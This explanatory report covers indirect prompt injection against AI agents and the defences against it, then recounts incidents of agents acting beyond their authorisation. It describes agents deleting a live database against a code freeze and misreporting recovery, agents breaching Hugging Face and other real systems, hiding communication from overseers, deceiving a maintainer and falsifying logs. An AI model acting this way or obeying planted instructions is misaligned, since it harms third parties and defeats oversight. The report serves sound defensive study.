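Early work on prompt injection mostly concerned users who typed instructions to get around a chatbot's restrictions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues described an indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), in which the attacker plants instructions in material the model is likely to read instead of entering them directly. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications they had built with GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and it followed instructions on the page even when the user could not see them.

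Greshake and colleagues listed other routes. An attacker could send the instructions by email, hide them in an image, or plant a short instruction that leads the model to fetch a longer one. An assistant that both reads and sends email could spread an attack like a computer worm, by copying the planted text into messages to the user's contacts. They showed that these attacks were possible but didn't measure how often they succeeded.

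Planted instructions have since turned up on ordinary web pages. The security company Forcepoint found ten such instructions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. One was written to make models credit a consultant and recommend his services, and others to make agents delete files, reveal a secret key or pay $5,000. A Google study of public web pages found that malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*. Neither finding shows how many agents followed the instructions. SC Media notes that the best-known examples are still research demonstrations.

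Coding agents have a particular weakness because they treat some files as standing instructions. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes an October 2026 case in which the company Forever Security found a file named AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder. It looked like engineering notes but directed agents to install malware. The researchers reproduced the attack with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. They don't know how the file got there but suspect a compromised website made the browser download it.

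### Poisoned tool descriptions

Tool descriptions are often in the context from the start, so a model can follow hostile instructions in one without ever using the tool. The security company Trail of Bits calls this "line jumping" in *Jumping the line* (2025), because the attack takes effect before any check on the tool's calls.

According to AI Central's newsletter article *The Model Context Problem*, researchers at Invariant Labs found that hostile instructions in a tool's description could make models leak private data. For example, a calculator's description might contain an instruction to read the user's private login key and pass it to the tool as an argument. A user who sees only the tool's name would think it was an ordinary calculator.

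Reading a tool's description before approving the tool helps, but a server can change the description later. Willison (2025) relays this warning from the writer Elena Cross, along with her warning that when an agent uses several servers, a malicious one can interfere with calls meant for a trusted one. The agent may then misuse the trusted server even if that server's code is sound.

The MCPTox benchmark tested 20 agents in August 2025 with 1,312 malicious cases, based on 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. AI Central reports that the attacks succeeded in 72.8% of cases against o1-mini, the most vulnerable model, and in more than 60% against several others. More capable models tended to be more susceptible, apparently because they were better at following instructions. These models are old, so the rates are a poor estimate for current agents.

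Attackers can also publish agent skills, sets of written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. OX Security, which sells security software, examined 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OX found prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged as suspicious and in 26% of the flagged skills. Code that ran on installation or import appeared in 16% of the flagged servers and none of the flagged skills. In the flagged skills, 44% contained instructions for the agent to send data out.

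These percentages describe only components that OX had already flagged, so they don't mean that a quarter of all skills are malicious. A scan of 3,984 skills from the ClawHub library by Snyk, another security company, gives a better idea of the overall rate. People confirmed that 76 of them, or 1.9%, contained malicious instructions. According to the technical report on the scan, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), software flagged the skills before people checked them. The true number could be higher if the software missed some.

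OX also reports that 82% of the servers, presumably meaning those it flagged, were already malicious in the first version it saw. A harness that asks for approval again whenever a description changes would therefore miss most of them.

### Instructions passed between agents

Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent delegate a task to another, based on a card that describes what the second agent can do. *One Agent to Rule Them All*, a presentation on attacks against A2A, points out that copying a card's text into the delegating agent's instructions gives the card's author a way to control that agent. The Hacker News' *Critical MCP and A2A Flaws* (2025) reports that Trustwave SpiderLabs found a rogue agent can also exaggerate its abilities so that it receives every task.

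Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, calls an attack that moves from one agent protocol to another "protocol pivoting". His June 2026 draft, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), describes four steps:

1. A planted instruction enters the text that an agent reads.
2. The agent calls an MCP tool that can reach an internal service.
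3. The agent delegates a task to a second agent, which accepts the request because it comes from inside the organisation.
4. The second agent deals with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

The second agent might have refused the same request from a stranger.

In October 2026 Mohiuddin announced that five organisations had fixed a related flaw in their MCP servers. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists them as Google, JPMorgan Chase, the software company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. Mohiuddin says five US federal MCP servers still have unresolved findings.

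The flaw is called server-side request forgery. A company's MCP server may have a tool that fetches documents from a web address. The server can reach the company's private network, which outsiders can't. If a planted instruction leads the agent to supply a private address, and the server doesn't check it, the server fetches the private page for the agent. JPMorgan's server had two fetching tools, one that checked addresses against an approved list and one that accepted any address.

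Checking only the address the model wrote isn't enough, because an approved website can redirect the request to a private address. A domain name can also point to a public address during the check and a private one moments later. Syed therefore recommends checking the actual destination at the time of connection and again after every redirect. Google's flaw, rated 8.0 out of 10 for severity, involved unchecked redirects. Its fix blocks forbidden addresses.

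The five fixes are good evidence that unrelated teams made the same mistake, although some of the details come only from Mohiuddin. They are weaker evidence that attacks can complete all four steps, because each one fixed a weakness in a single server. In June, Syed had described movement between protocols as an area for further analysis. Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec considers protocol pivoting a type of prompt injection, according to *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* ("AI agents can pass malicious commands to one another through MCP"). That describes how the attack starts, but the separate name draws attention to the trust between agents, which someone reviewing each protocol on its own could miss.

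### Measuring attacks with AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how often planted instructions work, using simulated workplaces where agents can read and change data. The first version pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, which gives 629 combinations.

| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 40 | 6 | 240 |
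| Slack messages | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one AgentDojo test, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. AgentDojo plants the attacker's text where the agent will read it, such as in the file containing the bill. Ordinary software then checks what happened to the money. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because the planted instructions might hijack that model too.

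The benchmark reports three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of combinations of user task and attack in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of these combinations in which the attacker's goal is met. If an agent pays a bill for the user but also sends money to the attacker, it fails on utility under attack, and the attack counts as successful. An agent that stops work when it finds a planted instruction keeps the attack success rate low but also fails on utility under attack.

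In 2024, agents completed fewer than 66% of tasks when not under attack, and attacks on the best agents succeeded less than 25% of the time. Adding a detector cut the attack success rate to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when they tried. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect a model's limited ability, so it needs to be read alongside the model's task completion rate.

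Researchers have since enlarged the test, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes more than 900 combinations. Some of the lost utility comes from flaws in the benchmark. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives an example in which the planted text replaces the payment details, so even an agent that ignores the attack can't pay the bill.

A developer can't use the 2024 rates to judge how vulnerable a current agent is, and any such rate depends on how hard the attacker tries. On InjecAgent, another early benchmark, attacks on GPT-4 with ReAct prompting succeeded 24% of the time, and 47% when the attacker added text to reinforce the instruction, according to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026).

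Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A developer might accept a 1% rate of accidental errors, but a 1% success rate for attacks offers little protection against someone who can send a hundred emails.

### Training, filters and confirmation

The most direct defence is to train the model to give the developer's and user's instructions priority over text from tools. *CARI* (2026), a paper on attacks against coding agents, calls this instruction-hierarchy training. The training adds no extra step when the agent runs, but the model can still obey planted text. The training can also go too far, because users sometimes want an agent to follow third-party instructions, such as the installation steps for a program. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard*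 (2026) uses, includes helpful third-party instructions for this reason.

Developers can also change the prompt. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) describes two simple methods. One puts separators around tool results, and the other repeats the user's request after them. Both add only a few tokens. A third method runs the text through a separate detection model and rejects it if its risk score is too high.

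A detector can prevent an agent from completing the user's tasks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports AgentDojo tests of a 2024 version of GPT-4o in which the undefended agent completed 60.9% of user tasks under attack. Repeating the user's request raised this to 69.9% and separators raised it to 66.2%, but a detector lowered it to 32.0%. These figures measure completed tasks, not successful attacks, so they don't show which defence was safest.

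A defence that stops a fixed set of attacks may fail against someone who knows how it works. Such an adaptive attacker observes how the defence responds to each attempt and changes the wording or approach until an attack succeeds. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences this way, and human attackers got past all of them, according to SC Media. This is strong evidence against relying on filters or training alone, although a defence that eventually fails may still stop careless attackers.

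Asking the user to confirm risky actions lets them stop the model before it does harm. In the email example, the user would probably refuse if the prompt showed the outside address and the attached invoices. They might approve a prompt that asked only "Send email?", since they could assume the message was part of the task. Confirmation also takes time, and people who approve dozens of harmless actions a day are likely to stop reading the details.

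*AutoDojo* (2026) reports that in an experiment called ASPI, agents became much more susceptible to injection when researchers put them in a state of seeking clarification from the user. A harness should therefore still check the agent's calls after the user has answered.

### Keeping dangerous abilities apart

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can access private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. The email assistant has all three abilities, and removing any one blocks the theft. The assistant could read only messages from approved senders, lose access to the invoices, or write drafts for the user to send.

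Outside communication includes more than sending email. If an agent can open any web address, it can put private information in the address, and the website's owner will receive it. A tool that seems only to read can therefore complete the trifecta.

Meta's "Rule of Two" extends the idea to harms other than theft. An agent should have at most two of three properties, which SC Media lists as processing untrusted inputs, accessing sensitive systems, and changing things outside the agent. Both rules are easy to apply because developers don't have to predict the wording of an attack. But many useful agents need all three properties. For example, an assistant that books travel from emailed invitations has to read strangers' messages, use the owner's account, and make a purchase.

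The rules also do not prevent all harm. An agent with no access to private data can still post spam if it reads hostile text and has permission to publish. Each remaining tool still needs limits, such as a list of approved recipients or a maximum payment.

### CaMeL

A developer can let an agent keep these abilities by locking in its plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, combines such a plan with checks on where each piece of data came from. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the latest invoice to the address in Priya's last email.

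1. A planning model receives the user's request but not the email. It writes a program that finds the email, extracts an address and sends the invoice there.
2. An interpreter runs the program and gives the email to a second model, called the quarantined model, which has no tools. This model returns only the address.
3. The interpreter labels the address to record that it came from the email, and keeps the label as the program uses the value.
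4. Before the invoice goes out, ordinary software checks the recipient and its label against a security policy. The policy might allow known contacts and block any other address that came from an email.

If Priya's email contains an instruction to forward other messages, it may fool the quarantined model, but that model can't call the mail tool. The program has no step that forwards other messages, and the planning model never reads the instruction. This separation of the two models is called the dual-LLM pattern.

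That separation can't protect the values in the program. An attacker who alters the email could make the quarantined model return the wrong address, and the program would send the invoice there. The labels and policies are meant to catch this second kind of attack.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with attacks that plant misleading data, and 23.1% of them succeeded against CaMeL's normal mode. The software dropped the label whenever the quarantined model extracted a value, so the policy treated an address from a stranger's email as trusted. The error was in the program rather than the idea behind it.

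CaMeL's strict mode stopped every attack in the test. It also tracks indirect influence, as when a program sends a report only if an email says the matter is urgent. The email determines whether the program sends the report, even though none of its text goes into the report, so strict mode also treats the decision to send as untrusted.

CaMeL guarantees that planted text can't cause a harmful action, however persuasive it is to a model, if the interpreter tracks every label correctly and the policies forbid that action. The researchers who tested CaMeL say that complete policies are much harder to define in real settings. They had also extended CaMeL's policies to cover the final answer shown to the user. An agent whose policies don't cover that answer could avoid a forbidden payment and still give its user a false summary.

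Like VisProg's programs, CaMeL's fixed plan can't adapt to what the data contains. If Priya writes that the address is in an attachment, a program that looks only in the message will fail. Letting the planner read the message would solve that problem but would also expose the planner to the planted text. According to SC Media, no mainstream harness has adopted CaMeL or the dual-LLM pattern.

### Better models or safer systems?

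Debenedetti and colleagues thought in 2024 that stopping stronger attacks would probably require significant breakthroughs in how well models distinguish instructions from data. The Chrome team concludes instead in its guidance that even a much better model could not guarantee protection, because models are probabilistic. Debenedetti later led the work on CaMeL, which relies on software outside the model for protection.

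The case for system design is stronger when an action is easy to define and the damage is serious. A harness can block payments to unknown accounts every time, while an attacker who keeps trying can still get past a model that recognises 99.9% of attacks. Better training also hasn't reliably made models more resistant, since the more capable models in both AgentDojo and MCPTox were often easier to attack.

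System rules are less helpful when the right action depends on what a message means. If a user asks an agent to do what the plumber's email requests, a rule that blocks every instruction in an email would make the task impossible. A rule can limit the payment and check the plumber's account number, but something still has to judge whether a request to leave the back door unlocked is reasonable. A better model would help with that judgment and reduce the number of attacks the outer controls have to stop.

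## When agents act beyond what was authorised

An agent can do serious harm without any attacker planting instructions in its context. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to free some space on her full laptop. The agent may get a folder's path wrong and delete her photographs. It may also delete them because nobody has opened them for five years and she told it to remove "anything I don't need", an instruction too vague to settle whether that was allowed. In the worst case, she has told the agent to leave the photographs alone, but it deletes them anyway because it can't free enough space any other way.

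The harness may receive the same command whether the request was vague, the path was wrong, or the agent went past a limit it had already acknowledged. Clearer instructions would help only with the first. A harness that blocks deletion in the photographs folder prevents the loss in all three cases. The user's authorisation is what she has agreed to, the agent's permissions are what the software lets it do, and problems arise when the permissions are wider than the authorisation.

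### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. By his account, he had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his approval. The agent then ran commands that wiped the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It also told him he couldn't restore the data, but he tried Replit's rollback feature and recovered it.

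When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked. This is a plausible thing to write after such a mistake, but poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

The freeze existed only as text in the agent's context. Replit had not separated the development database from the live one, so the access the agent routinely needed to change and delete test data also let it delete real records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate the two databases automatically. He also promised a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing anything. The separation is the stronger fix because it works even if the model ignores its instructions.

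### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the website that supplied HuggingGPT's models. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified vulnerability and bring back a string, called the flag, as proof. The company had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests to measure the most its models could do.

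The agents ran in sandboxes, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. They had no direct internet access but could install software through a package repository inside OpenAI's network. They were instructed to exploit only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. The three researchers, from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, because the specified vulnerability didn't lead to the flag. On 8 July, one such agent discovered that it could create folders in the repository and that other agents could see their names. It put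 a request for help in a folder name. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate their flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred from it that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. Much of their later work, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to fool the scorer they expected. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the calculated flags would have passed.

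One agent found working Hugging Face credentials that had leaked onto the public web, and posted them on the board. On 11 July, agents used the credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to get into its servers, mainly to look for information about the scorer. About 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), they ran their own commands on 41 production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of the infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the breach until a week later.

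In the transcripts, agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These passages contradict Fortune's (2026) suggestion that the models might not even have considered their work cheating, though not a Hugging Face employee's comment to the magazine in late July that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Agents occasionally acted on their reservations. One declined to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be social engineering (manipulating a person). Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

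The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of the analysis. They warn that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. The main events are well established because Hugging Face's and OpenAI's records support them, but the counts of what agents considered or intended are rougher estimates.

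OpenAI has since restricted network access from its research systems and moved high-risk code into separate virtual machines. It has also expanded the software that monitors models' reasoning and actions during training and tests. A severe alert now pages staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the run unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

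### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them a Claude model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations.

In each test, the model had to find a flag by attacking a fictional target. The prompt said that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but it set no limits on where the model could search. The machines were in fact connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, so the agents could get online without breaking out of it.

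The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs, it couldn't reach the fictional target and attacked the real company instead, obtaining credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. In every run it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
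- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, expecting the fictional company to install it. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, including one belonging to a security company, whose credentials the agent then used.
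- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it found evidence that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, it stopped.

Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of a problem. It says it will monitor test runs continuously, check its suppliers' environments more rigorously, and give its models more training on the kind of behaviour Mythos 5 showed. Anthropic considers it encouraging that its newest model behaved best, but the models faced different situations and the newest appears in only one run, which is too little evidence to establish a trend.

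### AISI's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in late July. It ran seven models on two simulated computer networks, where they had to find protected data. It allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and it turned off the developers' filters.

In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI's security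 team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

Nobody had told the agents not to target real people. AISI had assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need the instruction, so this is partly a case of vague instructions. A passage from AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison, leaves open how far the agent distinguished real people from characters in the exercise. AISI is now adding narrower network controls, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that each task has a solution.

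The rate of 10 in 122, or 8%, is not the chance that an agent in ordinary use will attack somebody, because the public doesn't get these models without filters and few users ask an agent to break into a network. Anthropic's review found six intrusions in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, a rate nearly 2,000 times lower. Those runs were also cybersecurity tests without the usual filters, so this isn't a rate for ordinary use either. The gap between the two figures suggests that the set-up strongly affects them. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that another testing firm also disclosed cases on the day AISI published its findings, so AISI's experience was not isolated among such tests.

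### Limits on what an agent can do

A developer can set limits that work whether the agent has made a mistake, misunderstood a vague request or exceeded its instructions. The most basic is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires.

| Limit | Example of what it catches | Example of what it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | An agent that edits addresses tries to delete customers | It enters the wrong address for every customer |
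| Short-lived credentials | An agent finds a password that leaked last month | It finds one that is still valid and uses it at once |
| Read-only by default | An agent writing a report tries to change the sales figures | It copies confidential figures into the report |
| Confirmation before irreversible steps | An agent proposes to wipe the live database | The user clicks "approve" without reading |
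| Reversible operations | An agent deletes a file that the system keeps for 30 days | It emails the file to the wrong person |
| Logs | An investigator traces a deletion to one agent | Nobody checks the log until months later |

Least privilege is hard to apply because a permission can allow more than its designer intended. OpenAI's agents needed to install packages, and the minimum access required for that also let them create the folders they used as a message board. Before early July, many of OpenAI's research agents also shared one login to the repository. In June, agents exploited a flaw in the repository to turn that login into administrator access.

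If the leaked Hugging Face logins had been short-lived, they might have expired before the agents found them. But an expiry date does little once an agent can issue its own credentials. In a later run at OpenAI, agents recovered a signing key and used it to create a new administrator login whenever they needed one. Keys used to issue credentials therefore need stronger protection than the credentials themselves.

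#### Approving without reading

Confirmation depends on people paying attention. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. A 2012 study of Android users by Felt and colleagues measured attention more directly, and found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions an app requested when they installed it. They weren't supervising agents, so the figure is only a rough guide to how closely people read an agent's requests.

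The number of prompts also affects how well confirmation works. If an agent asks for confirmation 100 times a day and the user reads one prompt in five, a dangerous request has an 80% chance of going unread. Confirmation is more useful when the harness lets harmless actions through and asks only about the few that nobody can undo. The maintainer who refused the code from AISI's agent was much better placed to spot a problem, because he or she was reviewing one proposed change to a familiar project.

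Another model can do some of the reviewing. OpenAI's coding tool has an optional mode in which a second model examines calls that need extra permissions before they run, and blocks the risky ones or refers them to the user. When OpenAI applied this reviewer to transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. The test was preliminary, and the agents in those transcripts weren't trying to evade the reviewer. An agent that was might split a dangerous action into harmless-looking steps.

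#### Undoing and recording

Replit's rollback recovered the lost database. Systems can build in the same protection by keeping deleted records for a while or saving a copy before every change, as long as the agent can't delete the copies too. Once an action has reached other people, no similar method can undo it. PyPI removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, but it had already run on 15 systems.

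Logs don't prevent unauthorised actions by themselves. Anthropic had transcripts of its earliest incidents from April, but discovered the intrusions only when it searched the transcripts in July. An agent may also be able to alter its own record. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool results in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all of them small and obvious tests. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may refer to different logs, but a false result in any transcript can mislead readers. A record is safer if software outside the sandbox writes it somewhere the agent can't reach.

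### Faulty tests, weak security or training?

Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", although it doesn't think the distinction is sharp. Anthropic has an interest in blaming the test instead of the model it sells, but its explanation fits much of the evidence, since it had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access.

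Faulty tasks also mattered at OpenAI. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents had much less reason to look for a workaround when they could complete the task. But impossible tasks are also common outside tests, for example when a file is missing or a password has expired, and a good agent should report the problem. Faulty tasks don't explain everything that AISI observed either, because some of its agents exceeded their remit even when they had the information they needed to solve the task as intended.

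A second explanation is weak security, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes alarms that OpenAI missed. Agents had built an earlier message board in May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the package repository to communicate. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the repository. OpenAI rebuilt it and fixed the flaw it had found, but the agents had a new message board the day after the tests resumed on 7 July.

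Better security would probably have prevented the breach, but it wouldn't explain why the agents attempted it. At AISI, the agents used internet access that the institute had given them, so, as Scientific American points out, they didn't break out of their sandbox.

The main evidence that training is one cause comes from OpenAI's own records. In one training task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, but the page it was using had no way to set it. The agent found that its browser had full control of the machine, gave itself administrator access and changed the time directly. It received a positive reward, so the training reinforced breaking in as well as setting the correct time.

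OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs for the research model that drove the attack. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply. The company had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and thinks this cooperation carried over to improvised channels. The transcripts are consistent with that explanation, as some agents gave up their own chance of completing a task to run an experiment for the others.

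AISI's results suggest the choice of model matters. Mythos 5 acted beyond the test's scope in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. However, a less capable model may attempt less because it can't create an account or write working malicious code, so the difference may not be purely one of disposition.

The behaviour that training produced also depends heavily on the situation. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with a model using the company's own commercial coding harness and standing instructions, which tell the agent to stay within bounds. The model's tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. This is good news for ordinary users if it holds up, but a developer who replaces the harness or the instructions can't assume that the agent will behave as before.

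The companies' descriptions differ partly because their cases do. OpenAI calls its models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which seems right for agents that acknowledged a limit and went past it. Mythos 5's package was more the result of a mistake about where the model was, which the model had nearly caught in its reasoning. The security writer Bruce Schneier uses a broader term, "genie behavior", in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The term suits an agent that fulfils a request by means its user never wanted, but it doesn't distinguish between a broken test, an open network and a bad lesson from training.

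At OpenAI, all three probably contributed. The company's records are fairly direct evidence that training rewarded similar conduct, but they don't show how much of the attack those rewards caused. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with the company excluded that question. According to The Decoder, METR wants later investigations to determine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. One way to find out would be to repeat part of the training without rewarding the break-ins, then give the original and retrained models the same impossible tasks.
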